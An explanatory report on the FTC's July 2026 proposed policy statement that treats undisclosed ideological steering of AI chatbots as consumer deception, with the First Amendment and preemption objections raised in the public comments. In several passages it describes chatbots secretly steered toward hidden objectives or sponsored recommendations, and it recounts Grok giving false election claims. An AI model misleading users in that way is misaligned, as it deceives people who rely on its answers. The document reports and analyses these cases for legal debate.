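# First Amendment objections to the FTC's 2026 proposal on ideologically distorted AI outputs

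## The proposal, the comment period and the law behind them

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces the federal law against deceiving consumers. On July 1, 2026, it proposed a policy statement (the proposal) about companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The FTC says such a company probably deceives its customers if it designs a system to pursue aims that they did not choose and would not expect, and does not tell them. The FTC is most concerned about ideological aims. The public could comment until July 31, and a number of civil liberties, free-speech and technology policy groups objected. They argued that an agency has to decide which answers are slanted before it can punish a company for them, and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, does not let the government make that decision about private speakers.

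### How a developer steers a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, which a developer builds in stages. In initial training, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next word. It can then continue a passage of text but is not much use for anything else. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation quote an engineer's remark that a model fresh from this stage often does not stop talking when it should. In post-training, developers turn the model into a product by training it to answer questions, take turns in a conversation and keep a steady personality. They do this partly by collecting people's judgments about which of several answers is better and training the model toward the preferred ones. Finally, the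 developer can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything.

The FTC's word "steering" covers choices at any of these points. Suppose a user asks whether a rise in the minimum wage cost jobs. A developer who wanted the answer to lean one way could tell the people who rate answers to prefer that lean, or could add an instruction to the system prompt, and the user would see neither. Developers use the same tools for purposes that few people object to, such as teaching a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions or to indicate uncertainty. The FTC is concerned with steering toward "objectives other than those that consumers ask for or expect," a phrase that Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* quotes from the proposal.

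### From the executive order to the comment deadline

The proposal began with Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Donald Trump signed on December 11, 2025. The order was mainly about state AI laws. In section 1, Trump complained that companies faced a patchwork of fifty regulatory regimes and that some states were making them "embed ideological bias within models." His example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination," which he suggested might force developers to make their models give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

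Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the secretary of commerce to publish a list of the most onerous ones, including any that might compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Under section 7, the FTC's chairman had to issue a policy statement within 90 days on how the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models. The chairman also had to explain when that ban preempts (overrides) state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models."

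Trump had used similar language in Executive Order 14319, from July 2025, which barred federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas." Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) compares that phrase with the FTC's wording. The earlier order covered only government purchases, but Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, applies to what companies sell to the public.

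The 90 days ended on March 11, 2026. On March 10, TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank in Washington, wrote to FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and commissioner Mark Meador, asking them to take public comment before issuing anything. Congress set up the FTC to have five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party, but by March 2026 it had only two, both Republicans. TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026) argued in part that because nobody on the commission was likely to dissent, outside comments could make up for some of the missing disagreement.

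TechFreedom also doubted that the FTC had much settled law on AI to summarise. The agency's website listed thirteen consumer protection cases involving AI, and none appeared to have ended in a decision on the merits. The FTC's earlier policy statements, on unfairness in 1980 and deception in 1983, had summarised existing law. TechFreedom thought the most the agency could do on AI was explain how it believed established principles might apply.

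The deadline passed without a statement, and in the meantime the Colorado law changed. *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), from the marketing trade publication PPC Land, reports that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued over the original law on April 9, and that the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. Three days later a federal court ordered Colorado's attorney general to hold off on enforcement. The legislature then repealed the law and replaced it with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The FTC wrote in a footnote to the proposal that the new version "poses many of the same concerns."

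The FTC released the proposal on July 1, sixteen weeks after the deadline, on a 2-0 vote. It was a draft for comment, as TechFreedom had requested. In the announcement (FTC, 2026), Ferguson said he wanted to hear from businesses and consumers about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends," and that their comments would help the agency write a final policy that served Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported for Reuters that Trump and other conservatives had accused chatbots of bias against them, and that the proposal was the latest attempt to use federal power against the alleged bias.

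The Federal Register, the government's daily journal, published the official version of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 7, with comments due by July 31. Anyone who waited for the printed text had 24 days to respond. The docket showed 40 comments on July 26, but that count excludes some of the most detailed objections, because TechFreedom, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others filed on the final day. By the following Monday, Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI 'Ideological Bias' Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026) had reported that opponents called the effort unconstitutional regulation of speech.

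### What a policy statement is

Agencies such as the FTC can write rules that have the force of law, so a company that breaks one has broken the law. Before such a rule takes effect, the agency normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and consider them. The Congressional Research Service's *General Policy Statements* (2016) contrasts these "legislative rules" with guidance documents, which an agency can issue faster because they are exempt from this procedure. The exemption is in the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies work. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* lists "general statements of policy" among the exceptions.

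A policy statement is quicker to issue, but it lacks the force of law. If the FTC adopts the proposal word for word and then concludes that a company has secretly steered its chatbot, it cannot charge the company with violating the policy statement. It has to bring a case under Section 5 and prove deception on the facts, and the company can answer that the FTC has misread the statute. Companies learn from a policy statement which cases the agency thinks it can bring and probably wants to bring. The law firm ZwillGen, which is sharply critical of the proposal, describes its legal status the same way in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026).

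The FTC did not have to request comments on its proposal, but it has requested them on other guidance. TechFreedom pointed out in March that the agency had done so for its guides to environmental marketing and to endorsements, and for several versions of its merger guidelines. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), from the law firm BCLP, describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of guidance and calls the decision to seek comment on one "curious." Taking comments can help the agency later in court. In 2010 a federal appeals court gave considerable weight to the FTC's reading of a statute, partly because the agency had taken comments when it did not have to.

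A document with no legal force can still change what companies do, because a company that knows which cases an agency intends to bring may prefer to comply even if it thinks it would win in court. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has acknowledged that regulated parties sometimes feel they have no choice but to comply. Ferguson raised the same problem in July 2024, when he was in the minority at the FTC. He dissented from a policy statement on franchise contracts and warned against announcing "de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement." TechFreedom quoted that warning back to him in its letter.

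### The test for deception

Section 5 bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce," but Congress did not define "deceptive." The FTC set out its own definition in its 1983 Deception Policy Statement (here, the 1983 Deception Statement) and still uses it. The FTC (2016) restated it in a policy statement about advertisements that look like other content. The test has three parts: there must be a representation, omission or practice; it must be likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances; and it must be material, meaning that it would probably affect what consumers do or decide about the product.

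The FTC's action against DoNotPay, mentioned in Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, shows how the parts fit together in an ordinary case. DoNotPay advertised an AI "robot lawyer." This was a representation, and a reasonable person could take it to mean that the software would do roughly what a lawyer does. If it could not, the claim was likely to mislead. The claim was also plainly material, since people would be paying for the software to avoid paying a lawyer. The FTC does not need to find a customer who was fooled or show that the company meant to fool anyone.

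Omissions can also be deceptive, and the proposal relies heavily on this point. A used-car dealer who praises the new paint but leaves out the flood damage may have said nothing false and still misled the buyer. Under the FTC's theory, an AI company similarly misleads customers if it advertises helpful, accurate answers without mentioning that it has trained its model toward some other goal.

In DoNotPay, the FTC applied the test by comparing an advertisement with what the product could do. Under the proposal, it would also look at how a company designed its model to answer and whether that design matched what users expected. This raises First Amendment questions because some of those answers are about politics, history and other matters of opinion.

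### The First Amendment vocabulary

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. A company does not violate it when its chatbot refuses to write a limerick about a senator. If a federal agency ordered the company to produce the limerick, or forbade it to, the company could sue the agency for violating its First Amendment rights. The Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), holding that a private nonprofit running public-access television channels in New York was not part of the government and so was not bound by the First Amendment in its dealings with its producers. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation cite the case against the FTC.

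When the government regulates speech, courts first ask whether the rule depends on what is said. If a city bans all loudspeakers after ten at night, the rule applies regardless of the message, and courts will probably uphold it if it is reasonable. A ban on loudspeakers used for political speeches is content-based, because a police officer has to listen to the message to know whether the rule applies. A ban on loudspeakers used to criticise the mayor is viewpoint-based, because it silences only one side of an argument. The Supreme Court treats viewpoint discrimination as an especially bad form of content discrimination. In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), it ruled against a public university that paid printing costs for student publications but refused to pay for one because of its Christian outlook.

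Content-based rules usually face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in constitutional law. The government must show that it has a compelling interest (a very strong reason, such as protecting children from serious harm) and that the rule is narrowly tailored, meaning it restricts no more speech than the purpose requires. Most rules fail this test, including California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The Court was not persuaded by the state's evidence that the games caused harm, and it noted that California had not restricted other violent entertainment for children.

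Commercial speech gets less protection, and most of the FTC's work on deception concerns it. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's core definition, speech that does "no more than propose a commercial transaction." A flyer offering winter tyres at half price is a clear example. Selling speech for a profit does not make it commercial in this sense, or every newspaper and novel would qualify. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Court treated a condom manufacturer's mailed pamphlets as commercial speech even though they also discussed sexually transmitted disease. It relied on a combination of facts, namely that the pamphlets were advertisements, they mentioned particular products, and the company had an economic motive for sending them. The FTC has drawn a line at commercial speech before, in a footnote that confines its policy statement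 on disguised advertisements to commercial speech it has authority to regulate.

The test for restrictions on commercial speech comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). A court first asks whether the speech concerns something lawful and is not misleading. The government may ban misleading commercial speech because the First Amendment does not protect it. If the speech passes this step, the government needs a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest and go no further than necessary. New York had banned electric utilities from running advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. The Court agreed that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban advanced it, but struck down the ban because it also covered advertisements for efficient equipment that might have saved energy.

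The level of First Amendment protection therefore depends on which speech the FTC would be judging. An advertisement that promises neutral answers falls under *Central Hudson*, and the promise has no protection if it is misleading. A chatbot's answer to a question about immigration proposes no transaction, so if it counts as protected speech, a government penalty for its slant would have to survive strict scrutiny.

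The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, which lawyers call compelled speech. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that West Virginia could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag, and in 1974 it held that Florida could not force a newspaper to print a reply from a politician it had criticised. The issue arises here because the FTC would let companies keep their own objectives without liability if they disclose them prominently enough. Courts more readily accept some required disclosures, particularly of plain facts in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe court costs.

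## The FTC's case for treating hidden steering as deception

The FTC starts with how AI companies sell their products. It says they market themselves "aggressively" as distilling all of human knowledge to solve whatever problem a user brings. By doing so, it argues, they have told customers, outright or by implication, that their systems "aim to produce the best output possible" within the limits of their technology and resources. Szóka and colleagues, who reject this reading, reproduce the marketing lines the FTC cites in its footnotes. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that "we're working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable." Anthropic wrote that speaking with Claude should be "akin to a conversation with a brilliant friend," and on its website it calls Claude "safe, accurate, and secure." xAI offers Grok as "your truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers."

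The FTC's argument is about what the companies say they are trying to do. None of them promised a correct answer every time, and the agency acknowledges that their systems "purport to only strive for, rather than guarantee, complete accuracy." A brilliant friend can be wrong about train times and still be worth asking. But if a third party has been telling the friend what to say, the advice is no longer what it appeared to be, even when it is correct.

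### From the promise to the violation

The FTC says that people act on the promise. They ask chatbots about schoolwork, health, money and relationships, and PPC Land reports that the agency cites Anthropic's research on users who asked Claude about personal development and spirituality. The FTC also says that consumers accept AI answers without further checking more than 90 percent of the time, though the objectors dispute what that figure means. It concludes that users reasonably expect truthful and accurate outputs. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that users "have no basis to believe" that undisclosed ideological objectives distort those outputs.

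Hidden steering is also hard to detect. A buyer notices a weak vacuum cleaner the first time they use it, but someone who asks whether a higher minimum wage cost jobs sees one fluent answer with no sign of its slant. Szóka and colleagues reply that users can easily put the same question to a rival service, but that helps only users who already suspect something. Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, is on the whole a critic of the proposal. Yet he too argues, in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), that alternatives are not enough if the practice is undisclosed and difficult to detect.

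The FTC accepts that AI systems probably pursue several objectives at once and that this "will often be consistent with consumers' reasonable expectations." A user who asks for a summary of a lease, for example, presumably also wants it to be short and polite, and does not mind if the developer trained the model to be both. The FTC sees a violation when a company steers a model toward an objective that users did not set and would not expect, and does not tell them, because the company is then "likely to deceive consumers."

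The deception must also be material. Under the 1983 Deception Statement, the FTC can presume materiality for express claims and for claims about a product's central characteristics, such as its performance, partly because businesses advertise what they think buyers care about. AI companies' marketing helps the FTC here. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, notes that the agency describes these companies as increasingly selling their products as more accurate or more neutral than their competitors'. Sayyed thinks the FTC should have to prove materiality rather than presume it for a whole industry. But he accepts that the FTC may well be able to prove it, since people may plausibly care whether a system's output is meant to answer their question or to advance an undisclosed agenda.

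The FTC says Section 5 prohibits deceiving consumers whether the motive is "profit, shaping public opinion, or anything else," and it treats obedience to a state law the same way. Sayyed calls this well settled. Szóka and colleagues object that the FTC has jurisdiction only over commercial speech, and that speech without an economic motive is not commercial. The two sides are partly talking about different motives, since a company's reason for steering its model can differ from its reason for advertising it. AI companies advertise to sell subscriptions, so their advertisements will usually have the economic motive that Szóka and colleagues require. The objection is stronger if the FTC treats the chatbot's answers, rather than the advertisement, as the deceptive speech.

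A company can avoid liability by telling its users about the steering. The FTC says it would have to "clearly and conspicuously disclose" that its systems prioritise certain objectives over what users request and otherwise expect, and so "dispel the notion" that they are getting the best answer possible. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that a one-time notice that later disappears into fine print would probably fail too, and that the further a design departs from what users would assume, the more visible and persistent the notice has to be. A chatbot that calls itself a conservative or a socialist assistant at the top of every conversation would presumably pass. The objectors say that this remedy creates a First Amendment problem of its own.

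### What the FTC leaves out

Language models sometimes produce confident falsehoods, such as a court case that never happened, because of how they generate text. Developers call these hallucinations. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC does not think hallucinations "in and of themselves" violate Section 5. The FTC says so in footnote 46, where it distinguishes errors caused by technological limits from errors a company chose. This exclusion follows from the FTC's theory, because a company that promised to try for the best answer, and tried, has kept its promise even if the answer is wrong. The exclusion also spares developers from liability for every mistake their models make, which would be close to a ban on selling them.

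The words "in and of themselves" leave ordinary advertising law in place. If a developer claims that its model invents sources in fewer than one answer in a thousand, but the model does so in one in fifty, the FTC could still bring a case over the claim.

In footnote 40, the FTC exempts two kinds of deliberate limits: refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect, and restrictions that a company imposes for cybersecurity. Sayyed considers these exemptions sensible policy but says the FTC has not derived them from the law of deception. If a model refuses a request because of a safety rule the company never mentioned, the company has frustrated the user's stated objective just as it would by slanting the answer. He thinks the company should have to disclose both practices or neither, unless evidence shows that consumers expect one and not the other.

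The FTC has a fair answer for plain refusals. Most users have probably seen a chatbot decline a request, and anyone who is refused knows it and can go elsewhere. The answer is weaker when a model omits something without notice, for instance by supplying working code without the one part that could help an attacker, because the user may never learn that anything is missing.

Much routine safety work also falls outside both exemptions. Instructions for picking a lock are usually lawful speech and have nothing to do with computer security, yet a developer might train its model to be cautious about them. PPC Land observes that the FTC never defines where routine safety training ends and prohibited steering begins. Sayyed asks the agency to expand footnote 46 so that it clearly protects safety training, refusals that follow a company's disclosed policies, and the ordinary balancing of several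 objectives.

### A sales promise or an opinion

On the FTC's account, the false statement in these cases is the company's description of its product. Suppose a developer advertises its chatbot as having no agenda but instructs raters, in written guidelines, to prefer answers that play down job losses from minimum-wage increases. The FTC could show that the advertisement and the guidelines do not match. It would not need an economist to establish how minimum wages affect employment, and the company would be just as liable if its preferred answer were correct. Sayyed similarly writes that liability attaches to the mismatch between representations and reality, not to the underlying design choice.

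The FTC can also rely on its substantiation doctrine, which requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product before making the claim. A developer that advertises a model as neutral in some measurable way should therefore be able to show its evidence. Sayyed also supports this part of the proposal, but would apply it only to claims that evidence could prove false.

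Several critics accept that hidden steering can be deceptive in clear cases. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation say that ordinary deception law may apply if a company tells customers its product does one thing while secretly designing it to do another. Szóka and colleagues agree that a chatbot may deceive users if it recommends products because of a hidden financial interest. In 2013 the FTC wrote to search engines about a similar problem, the need to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones.

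That concession gives the FTC its best analogy. If a chatbot recommends a mattress because the manufacturer paid it to, the user has received an advertisement that looked like advice. She also doesn't get the impartial answer she expected if the chatbot recommends a policy because its developer favours that policy. The FTC says motive is irrelevant, so it sees no reason to punish only the first. Szóka and colleagues would treat the two differently because a product recommendation with a hidden sponsor may be commercial speech, while an answer about public policy generally is not.

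The Supreme Court has also left room for laws against fraud. Sayyed cites *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), in which the Court again listed fraud among the few traditional categories where a content-based law does not automatically face strict scrutiny. But ICLE points out that common-law fraud requires the speaker to know the statement is false or misleading and to intend that others rely on it, and that the Court has insisted on exacting proof to keep fraud cases from discouraging protected speech. Deception under Section 5 requires neither knowledge nor intent, so the FTC can most easily invoke the fraud exception against a company that knew its advertising was untrue, as the developer with the slanted guidelines would.

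Both ICLE and Sayyed think the FTC was right to rely on deception and take no position on unfairness, the other half of Section 5. To show unfairness, the FTC would have to prove a substantial injury to consumers, which ICLE says would mean treating the chatbot's speech itself as the injury. In a deception case, the FTC can at least start from something the company said to make a sale.

### The earlier AI cases

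The FTC has brought a series of cases over companies' promises about what their AI could do. Mondaq's *One Year In, FTC's Operation AI Comply Continues Under New Administration* dates the campaign to September 2024, when the agency announced five enforcement actions at once under its Democratic chair, Lina Khan. DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer" company, was an early target. The agency has continued to bring such cases under Ferguson.

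Evolv sold AI-powered security scanners and claimed that they would detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. IntelliVision sold facial recognition software and described it as highly accurate and free of gender and racial bias. Workado offered a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98 percent accurate, but the FTC said independent testing had found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose text. A more recent complaint challenged Air AI's claims that its conversational AI product could replace human customer service workers and its claims about how much buyers would earn.

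These cases support the FTC on one important point, that an AI company's claims about accuracy can be specific enough to enforce. Nobody seriously argues that Workado had a constitutional right to claim 98 percent accuracy. IntelliVision is perhaps the most useful precedent, because the company promised that its software was free of bias and the FTC held it to that promise. Testers can check such a claim by running the software on photographs of people they can identify and comparing error rates across groups. They have no comparable set of correct answers for political slant, so the FTC would need either a way to measure slant or evidence from inside the company.

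The proposal also goes beyond the earlier cases. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts it with previous FTC work, which focused largely on claims about what AI could do. BCLP notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. The exception involves a company that made misleading claims about replacing human workers, a traditional advertising case unrelated to ideology. The FTC has not yet won a case, or described a real one, in which a company secretly trained a chatbot toward a political objective and sold it as impartial.

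The theory's closest precedent may lie outside AI. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment* likens the proposal to a warning the agency gave Apple News in February 2026, which treated the company's choice of stories as a possible deception of its users. The warning shows that the agency does not see the theory as limited to chatbots. It also makes sales promises harder to distinguish from opinions, because choosing which news stories to show people is ordinary editorial work.

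### Support for the proposal

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security think tank, told the FTC that the proposal was "an important step toward ensuring AI systems remain subject to Section 5" and asked the agency to go further. FDD's main worry in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) is foreign governments, which can influence chatbots without help from the companies that build them.

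The method is sometimes called model grooming. A state publishes large amounts of free material online, partly so that developers will train on it and chatbots will retrieve it. FDD says its research found state-aligned media overrepresented in American models' answers about international conflicts. It attributes this to the fact that state outlets publish a great deal, do not need paywalls, and share their stories widely with news organisations in developing countries. A chatbot that favours abundant and accessible sources will pick them up.

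FDD also adds to the FTC's argument about reliance by citing Pew Research Center surveys, which found that about half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. When Google displays an AI summary above its search results, users click on the summary's cited sources only 1 percent of the time. These figures are better evidence that people depend on AI answers than the proposal's single statistic, but they do not show what people believe about how companies train the models.

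FDD therefore argues that a company may deceive users by not disclosing that an answer relies heavily on a source such as Russian state media. It compares this to a celebrity endorsing a product without disclosing that the company paid them. It wants the FTC to say that companies must label such answers, and to treat good records of data sources as support for companies' existing accuracy claims.

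FDD supports applying Section 5 to AI and supports more disclosure. It does not defend the FTC's claim about developers' ideological objectives, discuss the First Amendment, or take a position on preemption. Its main request also fits awkwardly with the proposal. The FTC is concerned with companies that deliberately steer their models, and it excuses errors they did not choose. A developer whose model absorbed propaganda from the open web has not deliberately steered it. To adopt FDD's recommendation, the FTC would have to drop the requirement of a deliberate design choice, which is what limits its theory.

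ICLE gives the agency more limited support. It agrees that AI providers are generally subject to the FTC Act, that one national policy could serve consumers better than a patchwork of state rules, and that excessive regulation could harm innovation. It also accepts careful cases against false advertising of AI products. But it wants substantial revisions before the FTC finalises the proposal, and it opposes treating disagreement with a chatbot's answer as evidence of deception.

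Sayyed concedes points more central to the FTC's case. He calls hidden objectives a genuine consumer protection concern, and agrees that a company should not escape liability because it steered its model for political or reputational reasons or to comply with a law. He finds the FTC's standard for disclosure faithful to the 1983 Deception Statement. He also concludes that a company can deceive consumers if it doesn't disclose a material gap between what it says about its system and what it designed the system to do. He objects mostly to the FTC's proof. He thinks the FTC must establish what each company's advertising meant to consumers, what they expected and whether they cared, but has assumed all of this in the proposal. If he is right, the theory could succeed against a company with specific advertising and damaging internal documents, but it would not support a general presumption about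 the industry.

### Colorado and the power to override state law

The executive order directed the FTC to explain when Section 5 preempts state AI laws. The FTC concedes that Congress did not write preemption into the FTC Act. But courts can infer preemption when a company cannot obey both the state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The FTC relies on this implied preemption. It says that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with the purpose of Section 5.

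The FTC uses Colorado as its example. According to Steptoe, the agency describes Colorado as requiring AI companies to "avoid output that might lead to disparate impacts in various contexts." A practice has a disparate impact if it treats everyone by the same rule but produces worse results for one group. A minimum height for a job, for example, would exclude more women than men. The FTC predicts that a company under such a duty might alter accurate outputs to even out the results, then conceal the change so that customers do not notice the loss of accuracy. IAPP's *A View from DC* reports that the broad duty the FTC describes comes from the law Colorado repealed, but the FTC objects to the replacement too.

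The replacement, SB 26-189, is narrower than that description suggests. According to a summary of the published text by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, it covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about people in fields such as education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. It excludes AI systems not intended for such uses, which seems to leave out a general chatbot answering a question about history. Developers of covered systems must provide specified documentation, and businesses that use those systems must notify affected consumers.

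SB 26-189 also determines how courts divide fault when someone sues over discrimination that was already illegal in Colorado. A developer can be responsible only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The law gives individuals no new right to sue. PPC Land reports that only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 for each violation. Colorado classifies those violations as deceptive trade practices, so the state is also presenting its law as consumer protection.

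The FTC's argument depends on the incentive these provisions create, since none of them requires a developer to make its outputs less accurate. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants might fear being held partly liable in a discrimination suit. It might then adjust the rankings to bring the results for men and women closer together, while still advertising them as the most accurate prediction of job performance available. An employer that bought the software because of that advertisement might well have a complaint, and the FTC could reasonably call the advertisement deceptive.

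But the company can solve the problem by telling employers about the adjustment, as Sayyed argues using the FTC's own reasoning. If adequate disclosure changes what customers expect, a company can follow Colorado's law, disclose that it has done so, and also comply with Section 5. Steptoe also identifies disclosure as a way to satisfy both. Even a summary credited to the FTC, reposted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), says that a company "may be able to avert potential deception" by being truthful about its model's aims. Complying with both would be impossible only if a state required the alteration and also forbade the company to mention it, and the FTC has not identified a law that does both.

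ICLE compares the situation with *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), where the Supreme Court found that makers of generic drugs could not comply with both state and federal law. State law required them to strengthen the warnings on their labels, and federal law prevented them from changing the labels on their own. A software company that would prefer not to disclose its adjustments is in a much easier position. It may lose customers by disclosing them, but Sayyed says that such a burden is not enough to show that Colorado is obstructing Congress.

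The FTC cites one case on preemption, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline Co.* (1988). In that case, the Supreme Court held that Michigan could not require natural gas pipeline companies to get state approval before issuing long-term securities, because Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control over interstate gas rates and facilities. Congress has given the FTC no similar control over AI, and states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside Section 5 for decades.

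A policy statement cannot give the FTC authority it lacks. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation note that the Federal Communications Commission adopted a policy statement on internet freedom in 2005 and later tried to enforce its principles against Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the commission's order against the company in 2010, explaining that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority." The groups also point out that Trump's executive order asked separately for legislation to preempt state AI laws, a request that would make little sense if the FTC could preempt those laws with a policy statement.

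The FTC's position would survive these objections if it were limited to the claim that complying with state law is no defence when a company deceives its customers. The critics do not dispute that claim, and Sayyed would replace the preemption analysis with a sentence stating it. The job-ranking company could not then excuse a false advertisement by citing Colorado's law, but the law would remain in force.

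The FTC also has a First Amendment argument against laws like Colorado's. In footnote 44, it says a state could not constitutionally restrict truthful speech merely because the speech might lead someone else to commit disparate impact discrimination, but it calls the issue "orthogonal" to its own authority. Sayyed thinks that if a state forces companies to alter expressive outputs, they should sue it under the First Amendment, as a counsellor did in *Chiles* over Colorado's restrictions on talk therapy. To win, they would have to persuade a court that the outputs are protected speech, and the FTC would then face the same ruling if it tried to penalise the outputs itself.

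## Who objected and what each asked the FTC to do

The proposal's docket, FTC-2026-0859, had 40 comments on July 26, 2026, before the main objections arrived. Those objections came from groups that often disagree, including civil liberties lawyers, free-market think tanks and media reformers. Nearly all of them raised the First Amendment, but their requests ranged from withdrawing the proposal to carefully rewriting it.

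### Calls for withdrawal

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made the broadest constitutional case. All three campaign for free expression online and have urged the FTC to pursue real deception by technology companies. They say the proposal would have the agency judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the FTC's examples mark one side of a political argument as suspect. They also call the proposal a prior restraint (government action that suppresses speech before it occurs) and say it would enable jawboning (informal official pressure on private parties to change what they say). They want the FTC to withdraw it "in its entirety" and return to its usual work, such as policing AI companies' billing, data practices and marketing claims.

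The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) urged the FTC not to adopt the proposal. It argues that developers make editorial decisions when they tell a model what to say, and gives the example of OpenAI's published instructions that ChatGPT should not respond "with erotica or gore." In its view, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media feeds that most of the objectors cite, bars the government from using deception law to correct the ideology of such decisions. But the ACLU also wants the FTC to keep policing AI products, and once asked it to investigate Aon Consulting over marketing claims about Aon's tests for job applicants.

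Free Press, a media and technology advocacy group, asked the FTC to "withdraw and not adopt" the proposal. Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, call it viewpoint discrimination that would fail strict scrutiny. They add that the FTC has left terms such as "ideological" so vague that it could choose its targets at will. They defend efforts to correct racial bias in AI and sharply criticize Grok, which they say generated false claims during the 2024 election that Kamala Harris had missed the ballot deadline in nine states. But they say the FTC should not use its theory against Grok either, because the same First Amendment concerns would apply.

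The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm that promotes free enterprise, made the same request from the opposite end of the political spectrum. It argues that no government can reliably sort ideological disputes into true and false answers, and that requiring companies to print disclaimers would not solve this problem. It worries that a later commission hostile to capitalism could punish a company whose model stresses the benefits of free markets. The foundation shares the FTC's dislike of Colorado's AI law, but says the federal government should fight such laws by joining First Amendment lawsuits, as it did when xAI sued over the original version.

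### Calls for restraint

Four other objectors did not explicitly ask the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Szóka and colleagues, writing for TechFreedom, praised the agency for taking comments and asked it to "adhere to its longstanding deception doctrine principles." They argued that its jurisdiction extends only to commercial speech and that it cannot enforce a promise of objectivity without judging what is objective.

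Their request would leave little of the proposal. Szóka and colleagues say the AI companies' express claims about accuracy and fairness cannot support a deception case. Without a new policy statement, the FTC could still act against hidden paid recommendations, and perhaps against claims that are easy to disprove, such as a promise that a chatbot's advice will prevent most diseases.

The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) argues that the outputs of generative AI models are protected expression and that the FTC's deception authority covers only concrete claims that someone could prove false. The group, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, asks the agency to affirm constitutional limits and to decline to bring cases that would interfere with private expression. The FTC could publish the statement and still honour the second request if it never brought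 cases based on it. That would not remove the group's worry that companies facing possible liability will tune their systems toward whatever the administration in power prefers.

The other two, the R Street Institute and the Cato Institute, favour free markets and agree with the FTC that state AI laws are a problem. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, cite a count of more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states. They object that the FTC has confused a state requiring a company to build an ideology into its model with a company choosing to do so. The First Amendment protects the company's choice and restricts the state's power to impose one. They say that to find deception, officials would have to compare each company's stated ideology and source code with its model's answers.

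Purnell and Thierer want the FTC to focus on state laws that burden interstate commerce and leave the rest alone. The request is awkward because the agency would drop its claims about deception, where it has some authority, and keep its campaign against state law, where it has very little. They acknowledge that writing a national framework is ultimately up to Congress.

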